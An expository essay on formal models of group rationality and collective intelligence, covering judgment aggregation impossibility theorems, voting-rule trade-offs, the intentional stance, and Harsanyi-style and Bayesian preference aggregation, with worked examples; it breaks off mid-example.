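# Group Rationality and Collective Intelligence: Formal Models and Their Limits

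## What it means to model a group

Group rationality is the coherence of a group's judgments, beliefs and choices by the standards that apply to a single agent. Collective intelligence is how well a group solves problems compared with its members working alone. Philosophers, economists, political scientists and computer scientists have built formal models of both, mostly for committees, electorates, firms and markets. More recently, some have turned to AI teams, in which several AI agents, often copies of one model, work on a task and can exchange information.

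A formal model keeps a few features of a group and drops the rest. For example, suppose a club votes on where to hold its annual dinner. One model of the club is an aggregation rule, a function that turns the members' rankings of the restaurants into a single ranking for the club. Another model treats the vote as a contest in which members choose their ballots based on what they expect the others to do, and may rank their second choice first to keep a worse one from winning. The first model shows whether the club's ranking is consistent but leaves out whether the members voted honestly. The second covers honesty but represents only the individual members, not the club itself.

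### Agents, probabilities and utilities

Nearly all of these models start from agents. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List gives three conditions for agency. An agent has states that represent how things are (its beliefs), states that represent how it would like things to be (its desires or goals), and a capacity to act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals, in line with those beliefs. A person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea and walks to the kitchen meets all three. This deliberately minimal definition doesn't require consciousness, and even a thermostat might qualify as a trivial case.

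Models usually represent beliefs and goals with numbers. A belief becomes a probability between 0 and 1, and one way to measure it is through bets. In *Three kinds of collective attitudes* (2014), List considers a ticket that pays one dollar if a certain candidate wins an election and nothing otherwise. A buyer who gives the candidate a 0.6 probability of winning expects 0.6 × $1 + 0.4 × $0, or 60 cents, from the ticket. If the buyer cares only about the expected payoff, he or she will pay at most 60 cents.

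Many people do not behave like that buyer. Someone might refuse the ticket at 55 cents because the loss of 55 cents would hurt more than a gain of 45 would please. Utility allows for this: it is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and it need not rise in step with money. The expected utility of an option *a* is the sum, over all the outcomes *o* that might follow, of probability times utility:

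EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

An expected utility maximiser is an agent that picks the option for which this sum is highest.

### Games

When the outcome depends on the choices of several agents, the model is a game. It lists the players, what each can do, and the utility (or "payoff") each gets from every combination of choices. Game theory studies the outcomes that rational players produce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* notes in its definition that these may include outcomes none of the players intended.

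David Hume described a case in 1740 that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) models as a game. Two farmers, Fiona and Alan, each expect more corn than one person can harvest. Alan's ripens first. Fiona decides whether to help him, and when hers ripens, he decides whether to help her. If she helps and he does not, she gets 0 and he gets 4. Suppose that if he helps and she does not, she gets 4 and he gets 0, and that each gets 3 if both help and 1 if neither does.

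A strategy is a complete plan for a player, covering every point at which that player might have to move. Fiona has two strategies, to help or to stay at home. Alan has four, because he can respond in two ways if she helps and in two ways if she doesn't. We can solve the game by starting with the last move. If Fiona has helped, Alan gets 3 by helping and 4 by staying at home. If she hasn't, he gets 0 by helping and 1 by staying at home. He therefore stays at home in both cases. Fiona can work this out, so she expects 0 if she helps and 1 if she doesn't, and she stays at home too.

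The result is an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. With these numbers it is the only one. Yet both farmers would be better off with 3 each than with 1 each. Moving to that outcome would be a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves someone better off and nobody worse off, but neither farmer can bring it about alone. Neither has made a mistake, so any failure belongs to the pair.

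Some games have no equilibrium in fixed choices. In matching pennies, each of two players shows one side of a coin; one player wins if the sides match and the other wins if they differ. The loser would always rather have shown the other side. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, showing each side with equal probability.

### Common knowledge

Fiona's reasoning required her to know that Alan was rational and that he knew the payoffs. Longer games require more knowledge of this kind, and modellers usually assume all of it at once. The encyclopedia article *Game Theory* lists two standard assumptions: the structure of the game is common knowledge, and so is the fact that the players maximise expected utility. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

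The difference between common knowledge and something everyone merely knows changes what people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a puzzle in which two diners at a picnic have barbecue sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not their own. The cook announces that at least one person has sauce on their face, which both diners already knew, and says he will keep ringing a bell until anyone messy has wiped it off. At the first ring, neither moves. Each can then reason, "If my face were clean, the other diner would have seen no sauce and known at the first ring that the cook meant them. They did nothing, so my face is dirty." At the second ring, both reach for a napkin. The diners could not have started this reasoning without the announcement, which turned what each knew privately into common knowledge.

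### The intentional stance

List's three conditions mention beliefs and goals, which no one can observe directly inside a firm. Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, offers a test from the outside. He distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, one works out its physical make-up and applies the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will do what it was designed to do, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent and works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then which desires it ought to have. One then predicts that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs.

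For Dennett, anything is a genuine believer if the intentional stance reliably predicts much of its behaviour. The predictions need not be exact. In a typical chess position, the stance narrows a player's many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen worth considering. Dennett (1988), in *Precis of the intentional stance*, counts any system that passes this test as an intentional system "whatever its innards", so a group could qualify, since the innards could be people.

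An obvious worry is that everything would count as an agent. Dennett raises it himself, using the lectern in his lecture room as an example. If the lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we can predict that it will stay put, and it does. Dennett answers that this story adds no predictive power, because the audience already knew the lectern would do nothing and made up the beliefs to fit. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) studies when several simple AI systems might together form one agent with goals of its own, and the same problem arises there in mathematical form. If anything at all is given a constant utility, so that every outcome is equally good, whatever it does is a best response. The paper therefore defines a "non-trivial agent" as one that also behaves differently in at least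 two settings of its circumstances.

A deeper objection is that the test depends on the observer. Robert Nozick suggested to Dennett that Martians might be such good physicists that they could predict a stockbroker atom by atom, without attributing beliefs or desires to him. The broker would then seem to be an agent for us and a mechanism for them. Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something real. The broker could order 500 shares of General Motors with any of countless finger movements and vocal sounds, and the effect on the market would be the same. That pattern exists whether or not anyone notices it. People can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective matter. The reply applies fairly well to groups, since a firm can sign the same lease through any of several managers.

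Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on complex systems in Prague, uses a version of the test that allows for degrees. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), he counts a system as an agent if its description from the intentional stance is short and efficient. "The cat is chasing the mouse" takes six words, whereas a physical description of the cat would be enormously long.

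The philosopher Anthony Quinton thought that talk of a group's beliefs was "plainly metaphorical", a roundabout way of describing its members. List disagrees, at least for some groups. Economists model firms as rational actors, and scholars of international relations do the same with states. He argues that if the best available explanations require group agents, we have a provisional reason to think that such agents exist. By the same reasoning, the pedestrians on a street are not an agent, because calling them one explains nothing more. In his view, workers on strike are not an agent either, although they cooperate. A group whose members quarrel can still be an agent, as long as treating it as one helps explain what it does. The argument depends on the empirical claim that explanations in terms of individual members would not work as well, which may be true of some firms but not others.

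### Coherent, capable, or an agent

When people call a group intelligent, they may mean that its views fit together, that it gets things right, or that it has a mind of its own in Dennett's undemanding sense. A group can be intelligent in one of these senses but not in another.

Suppose a hiring committee has three members. One thinks the candidate is good at both research and teaching, another thinks she is good only at research, and the third thinks she is good only at teaching. By majority vote, the committee holds that she is good at research, that she is good at teaching, and that she is not good at both. Each member is consistent, but the committee contradicts itself, a pattern known as the discursive dilemma. If she is good at both, though, the committee is right on two of the three questions, while a second committee that unanimously thought her bad at both would be consistent but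 wrong on all three. An observer who treated the first committee as an agent, and knew that it rated her research and teaching highly and wanted someone good at both, would predict a job offer. That prediction would be wrong if the committee decided by its vote on whether she is good at both.

Five visitors to a fair might guess that an 80-kilo pumpkin weighs 60, 70, 78, 92 and 105 kilos. The average is 81, closer than any of the five guesses, because the errors fall on both sides and largely cancel. The crowd does very well by the standard of collective intelligence, and its estimate is trivially consistent because it is a single number. But the crowd has no desires, so nobody can predict what it will do next by attributing desires to it. List would class the 81-kilo estimate as an aggregate attitude, a summary of individual attitudes used mainly by the person who compiled it. The visitors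 need not know that anyone averaged their guesses.

A firm, by contrast, can have a coherent plan and poor results. Suppose a bakery chain sets out to become the largest in its city, but opens shops on streets with few passers-by, borrows on bad terms and loses money for three years. Someone who ascribes the plan to the firm can still predict a good deal of its behaviour. It will bid for the premises when a rival closes, and it will probably answer a price cut with one of its own. This makes the chain a better candidate for agency than the crowd, even though the crowd performed much better. However, Dennett, who starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward as the case requires, accepts that there may be no fact about what a badly confused system believes or wants. If the chain's actions stopped bearing any relation to its plan, ascribing the plan to it would no longer help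 predict what it does.

### What a full account would deliver

A complete formal account of a group would specify when the group counts as an agent, what it believes and wants, how well it performs against a stated comparison (such as its best member working alone), and how the group and its members affect each other. The following sections evaluate each model against these four requirements.

The farmers' game, for example, addresses only one of the test's demands, performance, by showing that Fiona and Alan could both do better. It gives no criterion for whether the two together make up an agent, and it assigns no belief or goal to the pair. It also fails the last demand, because it contains no group that could act on Fiona or Alan.

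A group of agents is not necessarily an agent itself. One reviewer of Kulveit's essay *Hierarchical Agency* (2024) illustrates this with a toy model in which a choice shows intent if some belief and some utility function would make it the single best option. Two players each toss a fair coin. Each may believe that the other would predict any fixed choice, as in matching pennies, in which case tossing the coin is the best option. The pair, however, has no opponent. Its two tosses yield the average utility of four possible outcomes, and choosing the best of those outright would do at least as well, so tossing is never the pair's single best option. The pair's choice therefore shows no intent, even though each player's does. The reviewer is not fully convinced that agents within agents are the right frame, but agrees that someone should answer the question of when a system of agents can pass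 for a single agent.

### Relations on one level and between levels

Existing mathematics covers the fourth demand least. Kulveit's team, the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, distinguished two kinds of relation when it announced its programme in 2022. "Horizontal" relations hold between agents on the same level, such as two people, two firms or two states. Almost all of game theory concerns these, and it has given exact meanings to words such as threat, cooperation and defection. "Vertical" relations hold between a group agent and its members, and the team knows of no comparably good theory for them.

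In game theory, economists often model a firm and its employee as two separate players who bargain over a contract. This model leaves out the fact that the employee is part of the firm.

Social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into a collective one, connects members and groups in only one direction. It describes how members' preferences produce a collective result, but not how the group then changes its members. In models of a market and its traders, influence runs both ways, though the team finds the range of interactions too narrow. Among other criteria, Kulveit would like a theory in which groups and members are the same type of mathematical object.

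Kulveit's standard example of what the present tools miss is a cult. In the conversation with Filan, he describes members who have lost some of their own agency to the group and act a little like robots on its behalf. When asked, they approve, because their utilities have come to match what the cult wants. A model that takes those utilities as given does not show a problem, however the match came about. A group's influence can also be good for its members, as in a family that leaves each of them more able to pursue their own ends. The group is not always the stronger party, either. Kulveit mentions a university's tea appreciation society, which has only a little agency of its own.

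## Can a group hold consistent judgments?

The hiring committee described earlier contradicted itself, although none of its members did. In 2002, List and the philosopher Philip Pettit proved that no voting rule can prevent this without giving up something most people would want from a vote.

### Three reviewers

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo review changes to a piece of software. All three accept the company's policy, which is to release a change if and only if it is tested and it is needed. They judge one change as follows:

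| | The change is tested | The change is needed | Release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Cleo | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each reviewer follows the policy, but the majority breaks it by accepting both conditions and refusing the release. This is possible because a different majority accepts each condition. Ada and Ben think the change is tested, Ada and Cleo think it is needed, and only Ada thinks both.

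In 1986, the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to the discursive dilemma in courts with several judges, and Pettit later named the general version. More conditions can make the mismatch between the group's votes worse. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) imagine three employees who own their company and are considering giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss is bearable. Each employee doubts a different condition, so every condition passes by two votes to one, yet all three vote against the sacrifice.

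The dilemma also arises when either of two reasons would be enough to support a conclusion. In an example from *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), an appellant should get a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced a confession. One judge accepts only the first ground, another only the second, and the third neither. Two of the three judges therefore favour a retrial, but a majority rejects each ground for it.

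### The theorem

An agenda is the list of propositions, with their negations, that a group has to judge. List and Pettit consider any agenda that includes two basic propositions and their conjunction ("both are true"). The reviewers' agenda has this form, since under the policy "release it" amounts to "tested and needed". Each member's judgments are complete (the member accepts every proposition or its negation), consistent (never both) and deductively closed (the member accepts whatever on the agenda follows from the rest). The aggregation rule should then meet four conditions:

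- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of such judgments.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if members swap ballots, so nobody's ballot has special weight.
- Systematicity: the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and it does so in the same way for every proposition.
- Collective rationality: the group's own judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed.

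No rule meets all four. The example of the three reviewers is enough to prove this, because universal domain requires the rule to produce a result for their judgments. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that only the number of supporters matters, so if two propositions have equally many supporters, the group must accept both or reject both. "Tested", "needed" and "do not release" have two supporters each. If the group accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept "release", which contradicts its rejection of "tested" and "needed".

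The proof extends to any larger odd number of reviewers by adding them in pairs, one who says yes to everything and one who says no to everything. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three propositions, so all three still have equal support. An even-numbered group can split equally over release, and it must then accept either both "release" and "do not release" or neither.

Nothing in this argument depends on majorities. A two-thirds rule fails too, and so does the perverse rule of always following the minority.

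Systematicity is the easiest condition to question, since Ben could reasonably say that the verdict on release ought to depend on the verdicts on testing and need. But even a weaker condition, independence, leads to an impossibility result. Independence requires that the verdict on each proposition depend only on the votes on that proposition, but allows different propositions to have different thresholds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes a 2007 result by Franz Dietrich and List for agendas like this one. They showed that if a rule satisfies independence, universal domain and collective rationality, and adopts any judgment that all members share, it must be a dictatorship, under which the group always adopts the judgments of one fixed member.

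Kenneth Arrow had proved a similar theorem about rankings in 1951. If Ada prefers x to y to z, Ben prefers y to z to x, and Cleo prefers z to x to y, then majorities prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x, which is a cycle. Arrow showed that with three or more options, no rule that always produces a coherent group ranking can meet all four of these conditions: it accepts all possible individual rankings, follows unanimous preferences, ranks any two options only by how members rank those two, and has no dictator. In a second paper, also called *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2004) compare the two results and find that neither is a straightforward corollary of the other. A ranking translates easily into judgments such as "x is better than y". Translating judgments into a ranking is harder, because a member's judgments show which set of judgments they think is right but not how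 they would rank the other sets. Dietrich and List later derived Arrow's theorem, for rankings without ties, from their result about dictatorships.

### Ways out and their costs

A group that wants consistent judgments has to relax one of the four conditions. It can give up universal domain and rely on its members' views being similar enough. Suppose an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, on every proposition, all the yes votes are on one side. The majority then agrees on everything with the person in the middle, whose judgments are consistent. The reviewers cannot line up like this. Ada, the only one in favour of release, would have to stand at one end. Ben would have to stand next to her to fit the vote on testing, but Cleo would have to stand there to fit the vote on need. Discussion might change members' views enough to make such a line possible, but this isn't guaranteed.

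Alternatively, a group can give up anonymity and put one person in charge, as many companies do with their directors. List and Pettit mention a milder version in which this person decides only when the votes conflict, and members can appeal.

Most proposals keep everyone's vote and change how the votes combine. On the reviewers' ballots they give different answers:

| Rule | Tested? | Needed? | Release? |
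|---|---|---|---|
| Premise-based | yes | yes | yes |
| Conclusion-based | no view | no view | no |
| Sequential: release, tested, needed | yes | no | no |
| Sequential: release, needed, tested | no | yes | no |
| Distance-based | tie | tie | tie |
| More than two thirds | no view | no view | no view |

Under premise-based voting, the reviewers vote on testing and need, and derive the decision on release from the results. They therefore release a change that two of them oppose. By the same method, the employees would give up a pay rise that all three want to keep. The members also have to agree on which propositions count as premises, and List and Pettit find no independent way to identify them. A reviewer who was most confident that the change should not be released might reason in the other direction, from "do not release" to "at least one condition fails".

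This method also gives people a reason to lie. If Ben mainly wants to stop the release, he can vote that the change is untested. The group then judges it untested by two votes to one and does not release it. This tactic would fail under a rule that satisfied independence, because Ben's vote on testing could not affect the verdict on release.

In **conclusion-based voting**, the reviewers vote only on release, and reject it. A member who cares only about that decision has no reason to lie. But if the programmer asks what to fix, the group has no answer, because a majority thinks the change passes on each count. That is a serious defect in a court or a promotions committee that has to justify its decisions. The chair can also manipulate the result, getting either outcome by choosing between this method and the premise-based one.

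Under **sequential priority**, the group votes on the propositions in a fixed order, except those its earlier decisions have already settled. If it votes on release first and testing second, it refuses the release, finds that the change is tested, and must conclude that the change is not needed, although two of the three reviewers think it is. If it votes on need second instead, it must conclude that the change is untested. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose which majority judgment is overruled.

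Sometimes a group considers issues in the order they arise. List and Pettit describe a political party that promises in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. Its earlier promises bear on that decision, and the party has to either keep them or revise them, even if an honest majority supported each one.

**Distance-based rules** choose the consistent set of judgments that is closest to the ballots as a whole. The usual measure is the Hamming distance, the number of propositions on which two sets differ. Ada's set differs from Ben's and Cleo's on two propositions each, so its total distance from the three ballots is 0 + 2 + 2 = 4. Ben's and Cleo's sets also score 4. The only other consistent set, "no" to everything, scores 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. The contradictory majority judgments would score 3, but the rule excludes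 them. So the three reviewers' ballots tie, and the group needs a tie-breaker.

The Hamming distance is open to dispute as a measure because it counts Ada and Ben's disagreement about release separately, even though it follows from their disagreement about need. Conal Duddy and Ashley Piggins proposed counting the smallest number of logically coherent changes that turn one set of judgments into the other. By that count, Ada is one step from Ben and one from Cleo, while Ben and Cleo are two steps apart. Changing the measure therefore decides the case in favor of releasing the change, because Ada's set now wins outright with a total of 2, against 3 each for Ben's and Cleo's.

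People can also manipulate distance-based rules by lying. Suppose the reviewers use the Hamming distance and break ties in favour of release. If Ben falsely reports that the change is untested as well as unneeded, Cleo's set wins with a total distance of 3, which prevents the release. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a cruder measure, which counts any two different sets as equally far apart, protects against manipulation. It also produces a three-way tie on the reviewers' ballots.

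**Supermajorities.** A group of consistent members judging *k* propositions stays consistent if it accepts a proposition or its negation only when more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members do. Fewer than 1/*k* of the members then dissent from each judgment the group makes. Even if no member dissents more than once, the dissenters make up less than the whole group, so at least one member agrees with every group judgment. Since that member is consistent, so is the group.

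The reviewers judge three propositions, so each judgment needs the support of more than two thirds of the group. In a group of three, that means everyone, and the reviewers reach no judgment on any of the propositions. A larger group will decide more but may fail to draw the obvious conclusion. Suppose that, of 100 reviewers, 40 think the change is both tested and needed, 30 think it is only tested and 30 think it is only needed. Each condition has 70 supporters and passes, but "release it" has 40 and "do not release it" has 60, so neither of those passes. The group could also accept whatever follows from the judgments it has already accepted, and would then release the change. But this gives up systematicity and again gives reviewers a reason to lie. If four of the 30 who think the change is only tested say that it is untested, support for that condition falls to 66 and the change is not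 released.

Supermajority rules already leave gaps in a group's judgments. A group that drops completeness, and so accepts such gaps, can require unanimity for every judgment. This rule satisfies universal domain, anonymity and systematicity, and the group's judgments are always consistent and deductively closed. Members gain little by lying about one proposition to influence another, but any of them can block a judgment. List and Pettit expect that in most situations such a group could get nothing done. Even with gaps allowed, the group has little choice of rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if a group may leave questions open, any rule that satisfies independence and respects unanimity gives the decision to a fixed subset of the members, which under a unanimity rule is all of them.

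### From consistency to agency

The theorem concerns voting rules, but List and Pettit (2011), in *Group agency*, defend a larger claim, that some groups are agents over and above the individuals who compose them. Their argument from the dilemma runs roughly as follows:

1. A group that pursues goals over time has to keep its judgments consistent, because contradictory judgments cannot guide action.
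2. No acceptable rule that settles each proposition by the votes on that proposition alone can guarantee consistency.
3. The group must therefore sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject.
4. So the group's attitude to a proposition is not a function of its members' attitudes to that proposition.
5. The group is therefore an agent in its own right.

The argument that a consistent group will sometimes hold views most of its members reject applies only to groups that must answer most of the questions they face. A group that required unanimity would stay consistent without ever overruling a majority, because it would have no view when its members disagreed. Having to answer most questions is a mild restriction for courts, companies and governments.

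The group's attitudes still depend on its members' attitudes, even if they are not a simple function of them. If the reviewers use premise-based voting, their nine individual judgments determine the result, but the three judgments on release alone do not. *Group Agency*, a review of List and Pettit's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, calls this holistic supervenience. One thing supervenes on another if it cannot change unless the other does. The review criticizes List and Pettit for leaving open whether this dependence is conceptual, epistemic or causal.

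An obvious objection to the final step is that all of this describes a procedure with rules. A spreadsheet could apply the premise-based rule to the reviewers' ballots and print "release" even though two of them opposed it, and nobody would call the spreadsheet an agent.

List and Pettit give a functionalist reply. Functionalists hold that a state counts as a belief or a goal because of what it does, such as responding to evidence and guiding action, not because of what it is made of. People are agents even though their brains also work by regular processes that neuroscientists can describe. On this view, the voting procedure is how the group has beliefs. The spreadsheet fails to be an agent because it has no goals and does not act, not because it follows rules.

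This is a good reply to the objection, but it makes the dilemma less important to the case for group agency. Three reviewers who vote once and never meet again may overrule their own majority without being an agent in any interesting sense. Conversely, a firm whose managers always agree could record its judgments, correct them and act on them, even though its views never differ from theirs. Agency then depends on how a group behaves over time, which should be assessed with behavioural tests. The dilemma does show that counting members' opinions on a question can be a bad way to predict what the group will do about it.

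*How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) challenges an earlier step. Even if few members believe what the group believes, the group's belief may still depend in a simple way on some weaker attitude they have to the same proposition. Ben thinks the change should stay back, but he may be willing to let "release it" stand as the group's view. If Ada and Cleo are willing too, the group's view matches an attitude that all three share, and there is no gap between the group and its members to explain. This seems logically right. However, Ben lets the view stand because the procedure produced it, so a full explanation of the group's view still has to mention the votes on testing and need.

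*Group doxastic rationality need not supervene on individual rationality* (2006) expresses doubt that a rational group needs even the looser dependence on its members' whole sets of judgments. It suggests that regular feedback between the group's rationality and some members' behaviour is probably enough. For example, the reviewers might notice a contradiction in the minutes and change how they vote, even though no fixed rule connects ballots to results.

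Court rulings can help test whether a group has views of its own, because later judges have to decide what an earlier ruling stands for. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* examines cases in which the US Supreme Court faced a discursive dilemma. If later rulings give premises held by only a minority of the justices as much weight as reasons supported by a majority, that would be evidence that the Court has a mind of its own. If the majority's reasons carry more weight, the Court's views would seem to reduce to those of its members.

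### The agenda, new information and action

The theorem takes the agenda as given, but the wording of the questions can change the answer. Suppose the reviewers use premise-based voting and someone replaces "Is the change needed?" with the odd but legitimate question "Are the two conditions either both true or both false?" Together with the question about testing, the new question gives the same information about each reviewer's views. Ada answers yes to it, and Ben and Cleo answer no. The group now holds that the change is tested and that the conditions differ, so it concludes that the change is not needed and keeps it back, even though no reviewer has changed their mind.

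Belief merging, studied in computer science, combines several databases or experts' reports into one consistent body of information without a fixed agenda. Each source contributes all its information, and users can put questions to the merged result. The difficulty remains, however. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Patricia Everaere and colleagues showed that the answers obtained from the merged information can contradict those obtained by having each source answer the questions and then voting.

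The theorem also applies only to judgments at a single moment. Dietrich and List asked in 2024 when a group's judgments respond rationally to new information. On their definition, the result should be the same whether the members revise their own judgments and then vote, or vote first and then revise the group's judgments. Premise-based voting can fail this test. Suppose the reviewers learn that the programmers test every change that is needed and no others. The group's judgments ("tested", "needed", "release") already fit this, so it has nothing to revise. But Ben, who is sure that the change is not needed, now concludes that it wasn't tested either. Cleo, who is sure that it wasn't tested, concludes that it isn't needed. If they vote again, both conditions fail and the group does not release the change. Dietrich and List prove an impossibility theorem for this problem too, which can again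 be avoided by relaxing its conditions. This theory treats judgments as all or nothing, but probabilistic beliefs raise similar problems.

Finally, even if the group judges that the company should release the change, someone still has to release it, and that person may be Ben. A consistent set of judgments gives him no reason to carry out a decision he opposes, or to report honestly what he thinks of the tests. List and Pettit's wider theory partly addresses this with three criteria for a well-designed organisation: how good its judgments are (epistemic quality), whether members have reason to do what the design requires of them (incentive compatibility), and control.

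Kwok and Li (2026), in *Group Agency and Egalitarian Corporate Structure*, apply these criteria to companies. Drawing on findings from sociology and organisational studies, they argue that the link between being a good corporate agent and having an egalitarian structure is not a coincidence. The case for equality has to rest on the three criteria and on evidence about how companies work. The impossibility theorem alone cannot support it, since a company run by one consistent dictator also has consistent judgments.

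## Combining the beliefs and preferences of several agents into one

Yes-or-no judgments are too coarse for many decisions. Whether a company should release a change that is probably fine depends on how likely a fault is and how much damage it would do. To maximise expected utility, the company needs a probability for each possible state of the world and a utility for each outcome, and both are difficult to get from members who disagree.

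### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, solved the problem for utilities. His theorem has three premises:

- Each member maximises expected utility.
- The group does too.
- The group respects unanimity. If every member finds one option at least as good as another, so does the group, and if some member also strictly prefers it, the group strictly prefers it.

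It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, *U* = *w*₁*U*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ, with positive weights. Harsanyi's original unanimity condition covered only indifference. That condition still yields a weighted sum, but the weights can be zero or negative.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the result with an example about fruit. Suppose Alice and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least. On each person's scale, a banana has utility 1 and a coconut 0. On the group's scale, a banana for each has utility 1 and a coconut for each has 0. Now compare two gambles on a fair coin:

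| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | Alice apple, Bob strawberry | Alice coconut, Bob coconut |
| Gamble 2 | Alice apple, Bob coconut | Alice coconut, Bob strawberry |

Alice has a half chance of an apple in both gambles, and Bob has a half chance of a strawberry. Both are therefore indifferent, and by unanimity so is the group. Since the group maximises expected utility, the two gambles must have the same average:

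½ *U*(apple, strawberry) + ½ × 0 = ½ *U*(apple, coconut) + ½ *U*(coconut, strawberry)

After doubling both sides, the group's utility for the apple and the strawberry together is the sum of a term for Alice's apple and a term for Bob's strawberry. When Bob is certain to get a coconut, a gamble affects only Alice, so the group must rank such gambles as she does. Her term is therefore her own utility times a constant, and Bob's term is likewise his utility times a constant. If both constants are 0.5, Alice's utility for an apple is 0.6, and Bob's utility for a strawberry is 0.8, then the group's utility is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.

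The theorem doesn't determine the weights. The unit of a utility scale is arbitrary, so doubling Bob's utilities and halving his weight doesn't change the group's preferences. The group needs a way to compare people's gains and losses to decide how much each person should count, and their preferences alone don't provide one.

### When members disagree about the facts

The proof also assumed that Alice and Bob agreed the coin was fair. In practice, people who want the same things often disagree about how to get them.

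Suppose Alice thinks the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.8, and Bob thinks it is 0.2. Unanimity still forces the group's expected utility to be a weighted sum of theirs. For every kind of weather *s* and every outcome *x*, leaving aside a constant, this requires

*P*(*s*) *U*(*x*) = *a* *P*ₐ(*s*) *U*ₐ(*x*) + *b* *P*ᵦ(*s*) *U*ᵦ(*x*)

where the subscripts stand for Alice and Bob. If *a* and *b* are equal, the group gives Alice's wishes four times as much weight as Bob's when it rains, and a quarter as much when it is dry. But a standard expected utility maximiser has one utility function for outcomes, whatever the weather. The two sides can match only if Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, if their utilities differ only in scale, or if one of them has no weight at all.

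In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) required a group's beliefs to depend only on its members' beliefs, and its utilities only on their utilities. They also required the group to adopt any belief that all members shared, and never to choose an option if every member preferred another. They proved that the group's beliefs must then always be those of one fixed member.

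In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, Mongin (1995) studied rules that combine whole preference orderings. He found that, under some technical restrictions, only dictatorial rules satisfy weak forms of unanimity, and no rule satisfies a strong form. To see why, suppose a group has two members, Alice and Bob, who differ in both beliefs and utilities, a case Mongin works out in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*. If the group must adopt every strict preference that Alice and Bob share, it has to copy one of them completely. If it must also adopt one member's strict preference whenever the other is indifferent, it can't copy either of them, because it would then be indifferent wherever that member is.

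One way to remove the conflict is to let the value of an outcome depend on the state of the world, as an umbrella is worth more in the rain. The group may then give Alice more weight on wet days. However, its preferences no longer reveal its beliefs, because a probability of 0.8 and a utility of 1 have the same effect on its choices as a probability of 0.4 and a utility of 2. Mongin finds this unacceptable because he thinks a theory of rational belief should be able to identify what the group believes.

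### The duel

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, blame the unanimity premise instead. They imagine two gentlemen, whom we can call Hugo and Felix, who have agreed to fight a duel at dawn. Either can still back out. Each gives winning a utility of 1, no duel 0, and losing, which is fatal, −5. Each is also at least 85 per cent sure that he will win. At exactly 85 per cent, each expects

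0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.10

which is better than 0, so both want to fight. A group bound by unanimity must want the duel too.

Averaging their beliefs gives each man an even chance of winning and an expected utility of 0.5 − 2.5 = −2. If the group weights the two men equally, it doesn't need a probability, because one man wins and the other dies in either case, so the average utility is (1 − 5)/2 = −2. They agree on the duel only because their opposite wishes and opposite predictions cancel out.

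*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) calls such agreement spurious. Mongin argues that a shared preference gives the group a reason to act only if the members' reasons support it, and here those reasons contradict each other.

Gilboa and colleagues therefore require the group to respect unanimity only between options for which all members agree on the probability of every outcome. They prove that this condition holds if and only if the group's utility is a linear combination of the members' utilities and its probabilities are a linear combination of the members' probabilities. The result for utilities follows from Harsanyi's theorem. The result for probabilities is more surprising, because the condition does not directly constrain the group's probabilities for events on which the members disagree.

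### Two ways to pool probabilities

Taking a weighted average of the members' probabilities is called linear pooling. Logarithmic pooling multiplies them instead, after raising each to the power of that member's weight, and then rescales the results to add up to 1:

Linear: *P*(*s*) = Σ *w*ᵢ *P*ᵢ(*s*)

Logarithmic: *P*(*s*) ∝ Π *P*ᵢ(*s*)^*w*ᵢ

In both cases, the weights add up to 1. With two equally weighted members, the logarithmic pool is the square root of the product of their probabilities, rescaled so that the results add up to 1.

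*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) compares the two rules in a variant of the duel. There are three possible states: Hugo is stronger and would win, Felix is stronger and would win, or they are equally strong but Felix would win because he has a better weapon. Hugo still assigns death a utility of −5, but the reckless Felix assigns it 0. With equal weights, the group's utility is 0.5 if Hugo wins and −2 if Felix wins. Both men then learn that Felix does not have a better weapon.

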